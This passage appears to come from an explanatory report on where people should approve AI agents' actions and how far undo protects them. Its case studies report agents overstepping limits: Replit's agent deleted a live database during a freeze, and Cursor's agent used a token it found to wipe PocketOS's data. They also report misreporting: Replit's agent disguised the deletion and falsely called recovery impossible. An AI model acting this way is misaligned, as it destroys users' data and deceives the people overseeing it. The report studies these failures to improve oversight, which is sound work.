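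Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the reverse, possibly because developers who publish their logs differ from other users or because the two teams counted questions differently.

Their data give another reason not to measure safety by interruptions. Users interrupted and pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when the user and agent wrote it together. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the agent's code and 0.15 in the jointly written code. Differences between the projects may explain some of the gap.

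*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that split its work into steps people could inspect and change. It concluded that to oversee an agent, people need to take part in its decisions as it makes them, rather than review them better afterwards. The test had only 16 participants, so it is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### What undo leaves behind

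If nobody interrupts in time, the remaining protection is undo. Designers build it in four main ways.

Snapshots are saved copies of a system. Neon, a database company, describes taking one whenever an agent changes an app, so that a user can return both the data and its structure to that moment. Restoring a snapshot discards later work and restores only the copied system. On Replit, which makes a coding agent, restoring a database does not roll back the app's code, or vice versa, according to the help page *Data recovery*. A user who restores only one may have code that relies on a table the database no longer has.

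Version control can restore files, but it normally has no record of the rows in a live database. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues describe two commands that did more than the user asked. One deployed a project but also overwrote a source file, which version control could restore if the developer had saved the file there. The other updated a database but also deleted three tables, which would have needed a database backup to restore. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands. The researchers found the extra effects by first running each command in a sandbox, where the database shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB.

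A delay gives someone time to cancel an action before it takes effect. Gmail holds each email for a few seconds, and the hosting company Railway keeps deleted data for 48 hours. A delay helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a database on Friday afternoon and the team doesn't look at it until Monday, a 48-hour delay will have run out.

Compensating actions counteract effects that have already left the system, such as refunding a wrong charge that the agent cannot erase. The idea comes from a 1987 database design called the saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each with another step that counteracts it. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that take a similar approach. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, which a separate undo agent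 reverses if a severity score shows that the changes have made things worse.

A refund returns the money but doesn't undo a rent payment that bounced in the meantime. Some actions have no compensating step, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would allow those only with explicit authorisation. It also notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's steps may require coordinating with the others.

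Rolling back the agent can cause new errors. *Revisable by Design* notes that software can always restore an agent's context to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the outside world. An agent that returns to the moment before it sent a payment has no record of the payment and may send it again. A system called ACRFence guards against this by keeping a separate record of irreversible effects and checking it before any retry. Such precautions seem rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

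Agents may also be more likely to take an action if it can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* gave 13 older agents incomplete evidence and asked them to take a reversible action. In one set of tests, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often than when the requested action was irreversible. In another set, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in half or fewer of the runs in which they acted, and a user who doesn't know about a problem has no reason to undo the action.

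A user who presses undo may expect it to reverse more than it can. *Task-State Governance* proposes a rollback screen that lists the steps the software can restore and marks the effects it can't, so that users don't assume everything will be undone.

### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He posted about it daily, and at first he loved it. The deletion happened on about the ninth day. The published accounts give this sequence:

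1. Lemkin declared a freeze. His instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025).
2. The agent queried the database and got empty results. It then ran commands that deleted the live data, SaaStr reports in its own account. The records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.
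3. The agent first told Lemkin that the database "appears empty", as if something else had cleared it. When he asked directly, it replied that it had deleted everything without permission (PC Gamer).
4. Lemkin asked about a rollback. The agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.
5. He tried the rollback anyway, and on July 19 he posted that it had worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the post.

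Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, perhaps because Lemkin had to start it himself. The accounts agree that he got the data back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable, but the cause is less certain. Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, and The Stack notes that he did not publish his full prompts. When Lemkin asked for a reason, the agent generated the widely quoted explanation that it had "panicked", but it also generated the false statement about the rollback.

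Lemkin had told the agent to get human approval for every change, but the software didn't make it wait for that approval, so the freeze was never an approval checkpoint. On July 20 he tried another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

Replit also used one database for both development and the live app, while SaaStr had assumed each had its own. In a separate development database, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases, and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

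Replit's public instructions already described a rollback that included database changes, as The Stack points out. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent described a recoverable deletion as permanent, and a more trusting user might have given up or started overwriting what was left. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

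### Stopping one command and allowing the next

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes watching Claude Code erase an online course platform on the night of February 26, 2026. The platform's database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages in a "state file", and he had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing setup and began to build everything again. Grigorev saw far too many new items, asked the agent why, and cancelled the command. Some duplicates already existed, but the interruption had otherwise worked.

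He then asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. While it did so, he copied the old Terraform folder to his new machine and pointed the agent to it. He did not notice that the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the items one by one. Grigorev read this, found it logical and let the agent go ahead.

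The command removed the database, the network and the servers. It also deleted the automatic snapshots he had counted on as backups. Around midnight he paid Amazon, the hosting company, for faster support, and its staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

Grigorev was an experienced engineer who was present and had already stopped one bad command that evening. The second command did not alarm him because the danger came from the state file. The same command would have removed only the duplicates if it had run with the file from an hour earlier. An approval prompt showing just the command might not have helped either, since he had read the agent's announcement and agreed with it. A list of what Terraform was about to delete would have given him a much better chance of catching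 the mistake.

He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Each night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can be read.

### One deletion, with and without an undo

Two months later, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to interrupt it. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and the hosting company, Railway, gave its own in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

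On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Anthropic lists using a credential that an agent happens to find as a typical case of overeager behaviour.

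The volume held the live database. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The data still existed. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether any recovery was possible. On April 27 he posted that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

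If Crane had deleted the volume by hand in Railway's dashboard, he would have had 48 hours to change his mind. The agent deleted it through Railway's API, where deletion took effect at once. Within days, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups, which made the same request much easier to undo.

A developer who labels tool calls in advance, as Magentic-UI requires, can't tell from the call whether a deletion can be undone. Neither could the model that estimated the 0.8%, unless the context happened to describe the hosting company's deletion rules. The agents erred in both directions. Replit's agent described a recoverable deletion as permanent, while Cursor's agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

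Recovering the data also did not undo all the harm, because the rental firms had already lost their Saturday. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) offers a way to account for such losses. It counts an action as reversible only if later actions can undo it within a set budget, and suggests that an agent consult a person before taking an action that fails this test. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible within a budget of one hour but reversible within a week, and then only because of backups that neither Crane nor the agent knew about.

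A company can't set such a budget sensibly until it knows how long a recovery takes. Grigorev's nightly test provides part of that information by restoring a real backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Until a company has run a test like that, it is safer to assume that a deletion is permanent and require a person's approval first.

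## Rules that say where a person must approve

Grigorev, Crane and Lemkin each decided for themselves what their agents could do without asking. Some governments now tell organisations when a person must be involved. Singapore's guidance for companies bases approval on the kind of action, while Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act bases oversight on the kind of system. In Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals, doctors stop approving each renewal in advance once the AI has built up a record. None of the three requires measuring how many errors the human reviewers catch.

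| | Singapore | EU, Article 14 | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary guidance | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Temporary agreements with single companies |
| What brings a person in | The kind of action | The kind of system | The AI's track record, within a list of permitted drugs |
| When the person checks | Before the action | Not fixed, except for biometric identification | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy, and later only afterwards |
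| What it asks about reviewers | How often they object and how fast they decide | Competence, and awareness that people over-trust machines | How often they agree with the AI |

### Singapore: approval before certain actions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance. IMDA released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

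IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee everything an agent does. It asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" that need a person's approval, and suggests four grounds for one:

- High stakes. Examples are edits to sensitive data, final decisions in health care or law, and actions that could make the organisation liable.
- Irreversibility, as when an agent permanently deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment.
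- Unusual behaviour. An agent might open a database that has nothing to do with its job, or choose a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user's own limits, such as a maximum price for purchases.

Under the second ground, the customer database task would have one checkpoint before the merge and another before the emails are sent. The third ground could cover actions that nobody thought to label. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database first took an access token from an unrelated file, which is the sort of behaviour IMDA has in mind.

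The organisation still has to work out which of its agent's actions are irreversible, and Railway's customers could not have told from the deletion call alone whether it was. IMDA's advice on enforcement is more immediately useful. For risky actions, IMDA prefers fixed rules in the software to instructions in a prompt, and Lemkin's freeze on Replit was only an instruction. IMDA also wants the software to refuse an action when the supervisor can't be reached or no approval policy covers it.

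A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, shows how fixed rules can work. Before each monthly run, the human resources director chooses which employee records the agent may use and sets limits on expense claims and the total bank transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director approves early in the chain, but approves specific values, which a plan in plain English usually lacks. An overpayment could still go through if the total stayed within the transfer limit.

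IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk. Its example is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which explains complex commands in plain language. One sample command copies a database into a compressed file named with the day's date. The explanation calls this "a read-only operation". The command doesn't change the database, but it does replace any backup already saved under that name. If someone runs it twice in a day and the second run fails, an empty file may replace the good backup from the first run. A user who relied on the explanation would approve the command without knowing about this risk.

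In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. An approved command can do something quite different after the project's files change, as `make clean && make` showed. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again, but only if its monitoring detects that the command looks suspicious.

### Auditing the people who approve

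IMDA warns that reviewers remain prone to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It recommends training reviewers in how agents commonly fail and choosing people who know the subject well enough to judge the action.

It also tells organisations to audit the reviewers regularly. Version 1.5 added two measures, the override rate and response time. The override rate is the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject or change, and a very low rate may mean they approve everything. Very quick responses may mean they have stopped reading. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

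These measures can identify a reviewer who approves 400 payments in ten minutes, but they can't show how many errors reviewers catch, and neither can the rejection rates for Claude Code's prompts. Setting a target for either measure would also make it less useful, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting a few harmless actions or waiting before they click.

Planting known errors among the real requests would show how often reviewers catch them, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. IMDA's suggested audits don't include this, but its framework allows it.

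### The European Union: oversight of certain systems

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person can repay a loan, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the agent that merges duplicate customers normally would not, even if the merge is permanent.

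Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
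- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

The article doesn't say at which step of an action chain the person must use these abilities. A company whose agent rejects job applicants could have a recruiter approve each rejection before the letter goes out. It could instead have someone watch the run and step in when something looks wrong, if that were enough oversight for the risk. In the first arrangement, the recruiter can stop any wrong rejection they notice. The second depends on someone watching at the right moment, and a stop button would not have helped PocketOS during a nine-second deletion.

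This vagueness is defensible because the same article covers credit scoring, exam marking and industrial machines, and no single checkpoint would suit all of them. But Singapore's voluntary guidance is more specific than Europe's binding law about where a company should stop its agent.

Article 14 does require human approval at a specific point in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are among the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

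Requiring the two people to verify the match "separately" makes this closer to an independent check than to two signatures on one answer. But both people still start from the match the system proposed, which may prime them even if they never speak to each other. Under the Act's preamble, automatic log entries may be enough to record the two verifications. A log can show that two people confirmed a match but not that each compared the faces, just as two nurses' signatures did not show that each had checked the dose.

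A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement is useful because some Boston nurses and pharmacists doubted an order but could not get it changed. Neither article sets a rate at which reviewers must detect errors or a method for measuring it. Because oversight has to be effective, a regulator could still ask a company for evidence that its reviewers notice errors.

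Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, so it is not yet clear how companies will meet them in practice.

### Utah: a doctor's approval that comes later and then rarely

Utah has put an AI system inside the medication process itself. State law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) suspend the enforcement of certain rules for a limited time. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It allows Doctronic, a health technology company, to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days in these steps:

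1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests.
4. It either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
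5. The renewal goes to a pharmacy with a notice that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The doctor's place in this chain changes as cases accumulate. The original agreement set out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
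| 3 | All later ones | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The state has since made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval.

That is a considerable improvement, because doctors would learn little about blood thinners from 250 renewals of mostly blood-pressure tablets. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of about 250. But one class contains both low-dose aspirin and the much riskier blood thinner apixaban, so a good record with aspirin could relax approval for apixaban.

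The agreement initially covered 192 drugs and combinations. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers, and the system can't start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Utah therefore considers the kind of action before the track record. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

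### How much a later review can still stop

A doctor who reviews a renewal after it reaches the pharmacy can't prevent the patient from getting the drug. But a renewal covers many doses, so a late review may still do some good. If a doctor finds a mistake in a 90-day renewal after a week and somebody reaches the patient, the remaining 83 days of treatment can still be changed, though the review comes too late to help a patient who reacted badly to the first tablet.

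In phase three, doctors would never see most mistakes. If they review 10% of renewals and notice half of the wrong ones they see, they find one in every 20 wrong renewals. That may be enough to show that the system has become less reliable, but it barely protects individual patients. A pharmacist could still catch an error, but Boston's pharmacists stopped few of the dangerous ordering errors, and a patient taking tablets at home has no nurse to question the order.

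### What the agreement rates measure

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results the state published in May 2026, covering the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew overly cautious.

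Of every 100 requests, about 72 led to a recommended renewal. The first doctor questioned six or seven of these, and about two were not accepted by either doctor. The other 28 requests went to a doctor, who thought about nine could have gone through.

The rise from 91% to 97% is less reassuring than it looks because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated. The second review could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. Both doctors also judged the renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a drug and the AI didn't ask again, the doctors might not have known. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which could expose that kind of error. State of Utah's *Healthcare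 AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

According to the slides, reviewers also agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a fair comparison, since doctors differ about borderline renewals. But the agreement rate doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors the doctors noticed.

A second Utah pilot shows how this can go wrong. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets the pilot leave phase one only if doctors agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance. For the next 1,000 requests, agreement must exceed 99%. If 10 of the first 250 decisions are wrong, a doctor who catches all ten agrees with 96%, and the pilot stays in phase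 one. A doctor who catches only four agrees with 98.4%, and the pilot passes. The state can therefore stop requiring advance approval sooner when reviewers are less attentive.

Even perfect reviewers would learn little about rare dangers from 250 cases. If the AI makes a particular dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that it won't occur in the first 250 (0.999²⁵⁰). A good record is also evidence only about the version of the system that was reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and a version that approves more readily could make errors that the cautious one did not.

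### What critics say and how Utah answers

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. According to News From The States, the state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor still reviewed every refill, and pointed out that it could change or cancel the programme if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

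That answers concerns about phase one well, but the critics worry mainly about what comes after it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board in May. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time. It argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently.

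Doctronic partly answers the first point in its proposal, where it says that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than what they replace, and patients who would otherwise run out of medicine also benefit. On the second point, the state relies on its staged approach and on outside checks. It has started an independent evaluation and third-party validation of the data, which until then came from Doctronic's own doctors. Validation can confirm that the doctors agreed 91% of the time, but finding what they missed would require planted errors or a fresh review by doctors who hadn't seen the AI's recommendation.

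Another dispute is about who answers for a mistake. In a journal commentary reported by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The state answers that every refill carries a licensed doctor's name, that companies must insure themselves or hold malpractice cover for AI errors, and that patients keep their right to sue. However, the named doctor may not have reviewed the case. The agreement protects doctors from certain disciplinary action when their only part in a renewal was to rely on the AI and be its named prescriber. Phase-two renewals carry a notice that they came from an AI system. Without it, a pharmacist who saw the name could easily assume that a doctor had already approved the renewal.

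### Where the Utah pilots stand

Seven months into the programme, Doctronic was still in phase one, in which a doctor approves every renewal in advance. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately trying to mislead the system might exploit. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

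The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements for an experiment and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic's first 12-month term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a decision by the office. The office still lists the company among its refill pilots. The programme is growing. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes pilots for acne care and postpartum physical therapy, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

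Nolla Health's acne pilot lets AI diagnose patients and start treatment, so the state has set tighter terms. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. To switch to weekly reviews after prescriptions are sent, the company needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no missed "hard stops". These are conditions, such as pregnancy, that must always send a patient to a person. The hard-stop rule is a better test of the AI than agreement alone, because the state has defined in advance what counts as a miss.

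After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, the company must report to the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. This protects later patients only if somebody recognises that the prescription caused the harm.

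## How far the medication evidence applies to AI agents

In Utah, doctors review an AI system used in the medication process, but most AI agents work on files, databases and messages. For those agents, the hospital studies are good evidence of where a check has to come, but a poor guide to how many errors it will catch, because that depends on who is checking, what they can see and how much they have to review.

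| Check | Is there a later check? | Does the checker judge independently? | What the checker sees | How many items? | Can anyone undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist and nurse reading a doctor's order | Yes, until the patient gets the drug | Mostly, but from shared records | The order; the nurse also sees the patient | Every order | Yes, until the patient gets the drug |
| Second nurse before an injection | No | Rarely | Syringe and chart, often after hearing the answer | Most doses | No |
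| Bar-code scan | No | Yes, but it takes the order as correct | Label and wristband | Every dose | No |
| User approving Claude Code's commands | Sometimes | Often judges only whether the command looks plausible | One command | Dozens or hundreds | Depends on the command |
| User accepting a Magentic-UI plan | Yes, for some actions | No, the agent wrote the plan | An outline of the steps | A few per task | Yes, nothing has run |
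| Utah doctor approving a renewal in phase one | Yes, the pharmacist | No, the AI has already made a recommendation | Facts the AI gathered | At least 250 per drug group | In part, by stopping later doses |

The first row has the best conditions, and even there staff caught only 48% of dangerous ordering errors.

### An injection and a deleted database

Once Cursor's agent had deleted PocketOS's storage volume, it was too late to intercept the error, just as it was after a Boston nurse had injected the wrong drug. This part of the comparison holds whether or not nurses resemble AI agents.

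*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for hospitals starting to use agents, makes a similar distinction. It calls for a person to approve each clinical order and each change to a medication list. It allows review afterwards only if staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve one by one, and the hospital can reliably spot unusual ones before they do harm.

The hospital studies also show that a second person in the right place may catch very little, as happened with the primed checks in Sydney. An agent that checks its own work has a similar problem. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a command line. They tried to verify their finished solutions 99.5% of the time, but many wrong solutions remained. When a check exposed a mistake, the agents fixed it only 49% of the time.

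### Later steps that don't check earlier ones

Hospitals are better placed to catch early mistakes because a different person usually handles each step. Nurses in Boston stopped 55 ordering errors during their ordinary work. In an agent's chain, the same model often takes every step, and it seems to catch far fewer early mistakes.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left behind. Hidden tests graded the work, but the agents never saw the results. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains.

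The agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the tests that failed. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Some of those requests were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the original developers' code. Each request started a new conversation, so an agent in one long session might have more context and do better.

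The 48% figure from Boston is therefore probably too optimistic for an agent's early mistakes, unless another person or a program checks the intermediate results. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to "check before you build on it". After an agent repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened.

### Where agents differ from hospitals

A drug order leads to one irreversible act, giving the dose, and staff know in advance what it will be, so a hospital can send a second nurse to the bedside to check it. An agent's chain can contain several irreversible acts. The customer database task permanently merges each pair of contacts and emails each merged customer, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's data took an irreversible step that nobody had planned. A company therefore has to work out which of its agent's actions are irreversible before it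 can decide where to put the human check.

Nurses also handle the drug as part of their work and can see the patient. A nurse who knows that a patient's kidneys have failed has a reason to question a potassium order, even if the order looks normal. Someone approving an agent's command may have only one line of text and no memory of the project. This is a reason to expect approvers to do worse than nurses, unless the software gives them the missing context.

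Pausing is easier with agents than with medication, because a delayed drug can hurt a patient, while a coding agent can usually wait for an hour without harm. A few false alarms also do little damage. In some of their tests, Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, and the agents completed at most two percentage points fewer projects. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit of having a supervisor. Within limits, then, a check on an agent can be stricter than a check on medication.

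Some agents can't simply stop, though. If an agent routes a hospital's messages, somebody else has to route them while it is paused, so the hospital guide calls for a fallback procedure. A paused agent's information also goes out of date. If it proposes a change to a medication list and waits until evening for approval, the patient's condition may have changed by then.

Agents can also act too fast for a person to interrupt, as at PocketOS, so the software itself has to hold an irreversible action until someone approves it. Speed helps with automatic checks, because a program can examine every step and sometimes test an action in a sandbox first, whereas an injection can't be tested on a copy of the patient. Sandbox tests don't work for every agent action either, since sending an email in a copy of the mail system doesn't reveal how a customer will react to it.

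### Ten steps, one of them irreversible

Suppose an agent's task has ten steps, and only the tenth is irreversible. If each step has a 95% chance of being right when every earlier step was right, all ten are right in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰), and about 40% contain at least one error.

A human review after step 10 comes too late to stop the error in any of those runs. If the review comes just before step 10, a reviewer who catches 90% of the faulty runs leaves 4% of all runs faulty (0.40 × 0.10), and one who catches 13.6% leaves 35% (0.40 × 0.864).

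The 90% is an assumption. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's testers and is used here as an illustration. The testers judged single commands rather than nine finished steps and a proposed tenth.

The calculation also assumes that:

- any remaining error makes step 10 harmful;
- the agent doesn't fix its own mistakes;
- once the reviewer objects, the agent corrects the work without making a new mistake;
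- the reviewer sees exactly what step 10 will do.

The last assumption matters a great deal because an agent can propose a click on July 4th and then select July 9th. If all errors at step 10 happen this way, after approval, the better reviewer leaves errors in about 8.5% of runs instead of 4%.

Now add a review of the plan before step 1. It can catch only errors that are already in the plan. Suppose those are the sole problem in a quarter of the faulty runs, and that the same person does both reviews with the same detection rate:

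| When the person reviews | Error gets through if they catch 90% | Error gets through if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| After step 10 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| The plan only | 31.1% | 38.8% |
| Just before step 10 | 4.0% | 34.7% |
| The plan and just before step 10 | 3.1% | 33.5% |

If s is the share of faulty runs whose only errors are in the plan, and d is the detection rate, the last row is 0.401 × (1 − s × d) × (1 − d). If s is 25%, even a perfect plan review would, on its own, leave 30% of runs with an error. If there is already a review before step 10, adding the plan review lowers the share of runs with an error by only about one percentage point. It may still be worthwhile because it can prevent nine steps of work on the wrong task.

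Like a hospital's medication chain, this chain has one irreversible step, at the end. If steps 4 and 7 were irreversible too, a perfect review before step 10 would come too late in 30% of runs (1 − 0.95⁷). Reviews before all three steps, each catching 90% of the faulty work that reaches it, would lower that share to below 5%. But the person would have to review three times per task, and may give each request less attention as the number of requests grows.

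### Whether another AI can do the reviewing

Moving the review to the right place achieves little if the reviewer misses most errors. A second AI model is an obvious choice of reviewer because it doesn't tire. Anthropic's classifier also stopped 89% of the planted dangerous commands, but ordinary mistakes are harder to recognise.

Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the other three, all GPT models, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The wrong code had already got past the agent that wrote it, so these mistakes were probably harder to spot than most.

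The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code but only 37–52% of the wrong code from other models. A company that uses the same GPT model to write and review code would therefore get a much less strict review than if that model reviewed another model's code.

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together. By the paper's formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single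 model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. In one set of tests on 15 openly available models, Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. With a correlation of 0.36, both checkers would accept 4.2% of false claims, and with 0.26, 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate would help more than using checkers from different families, reducing the 4.2% to 2.0%.

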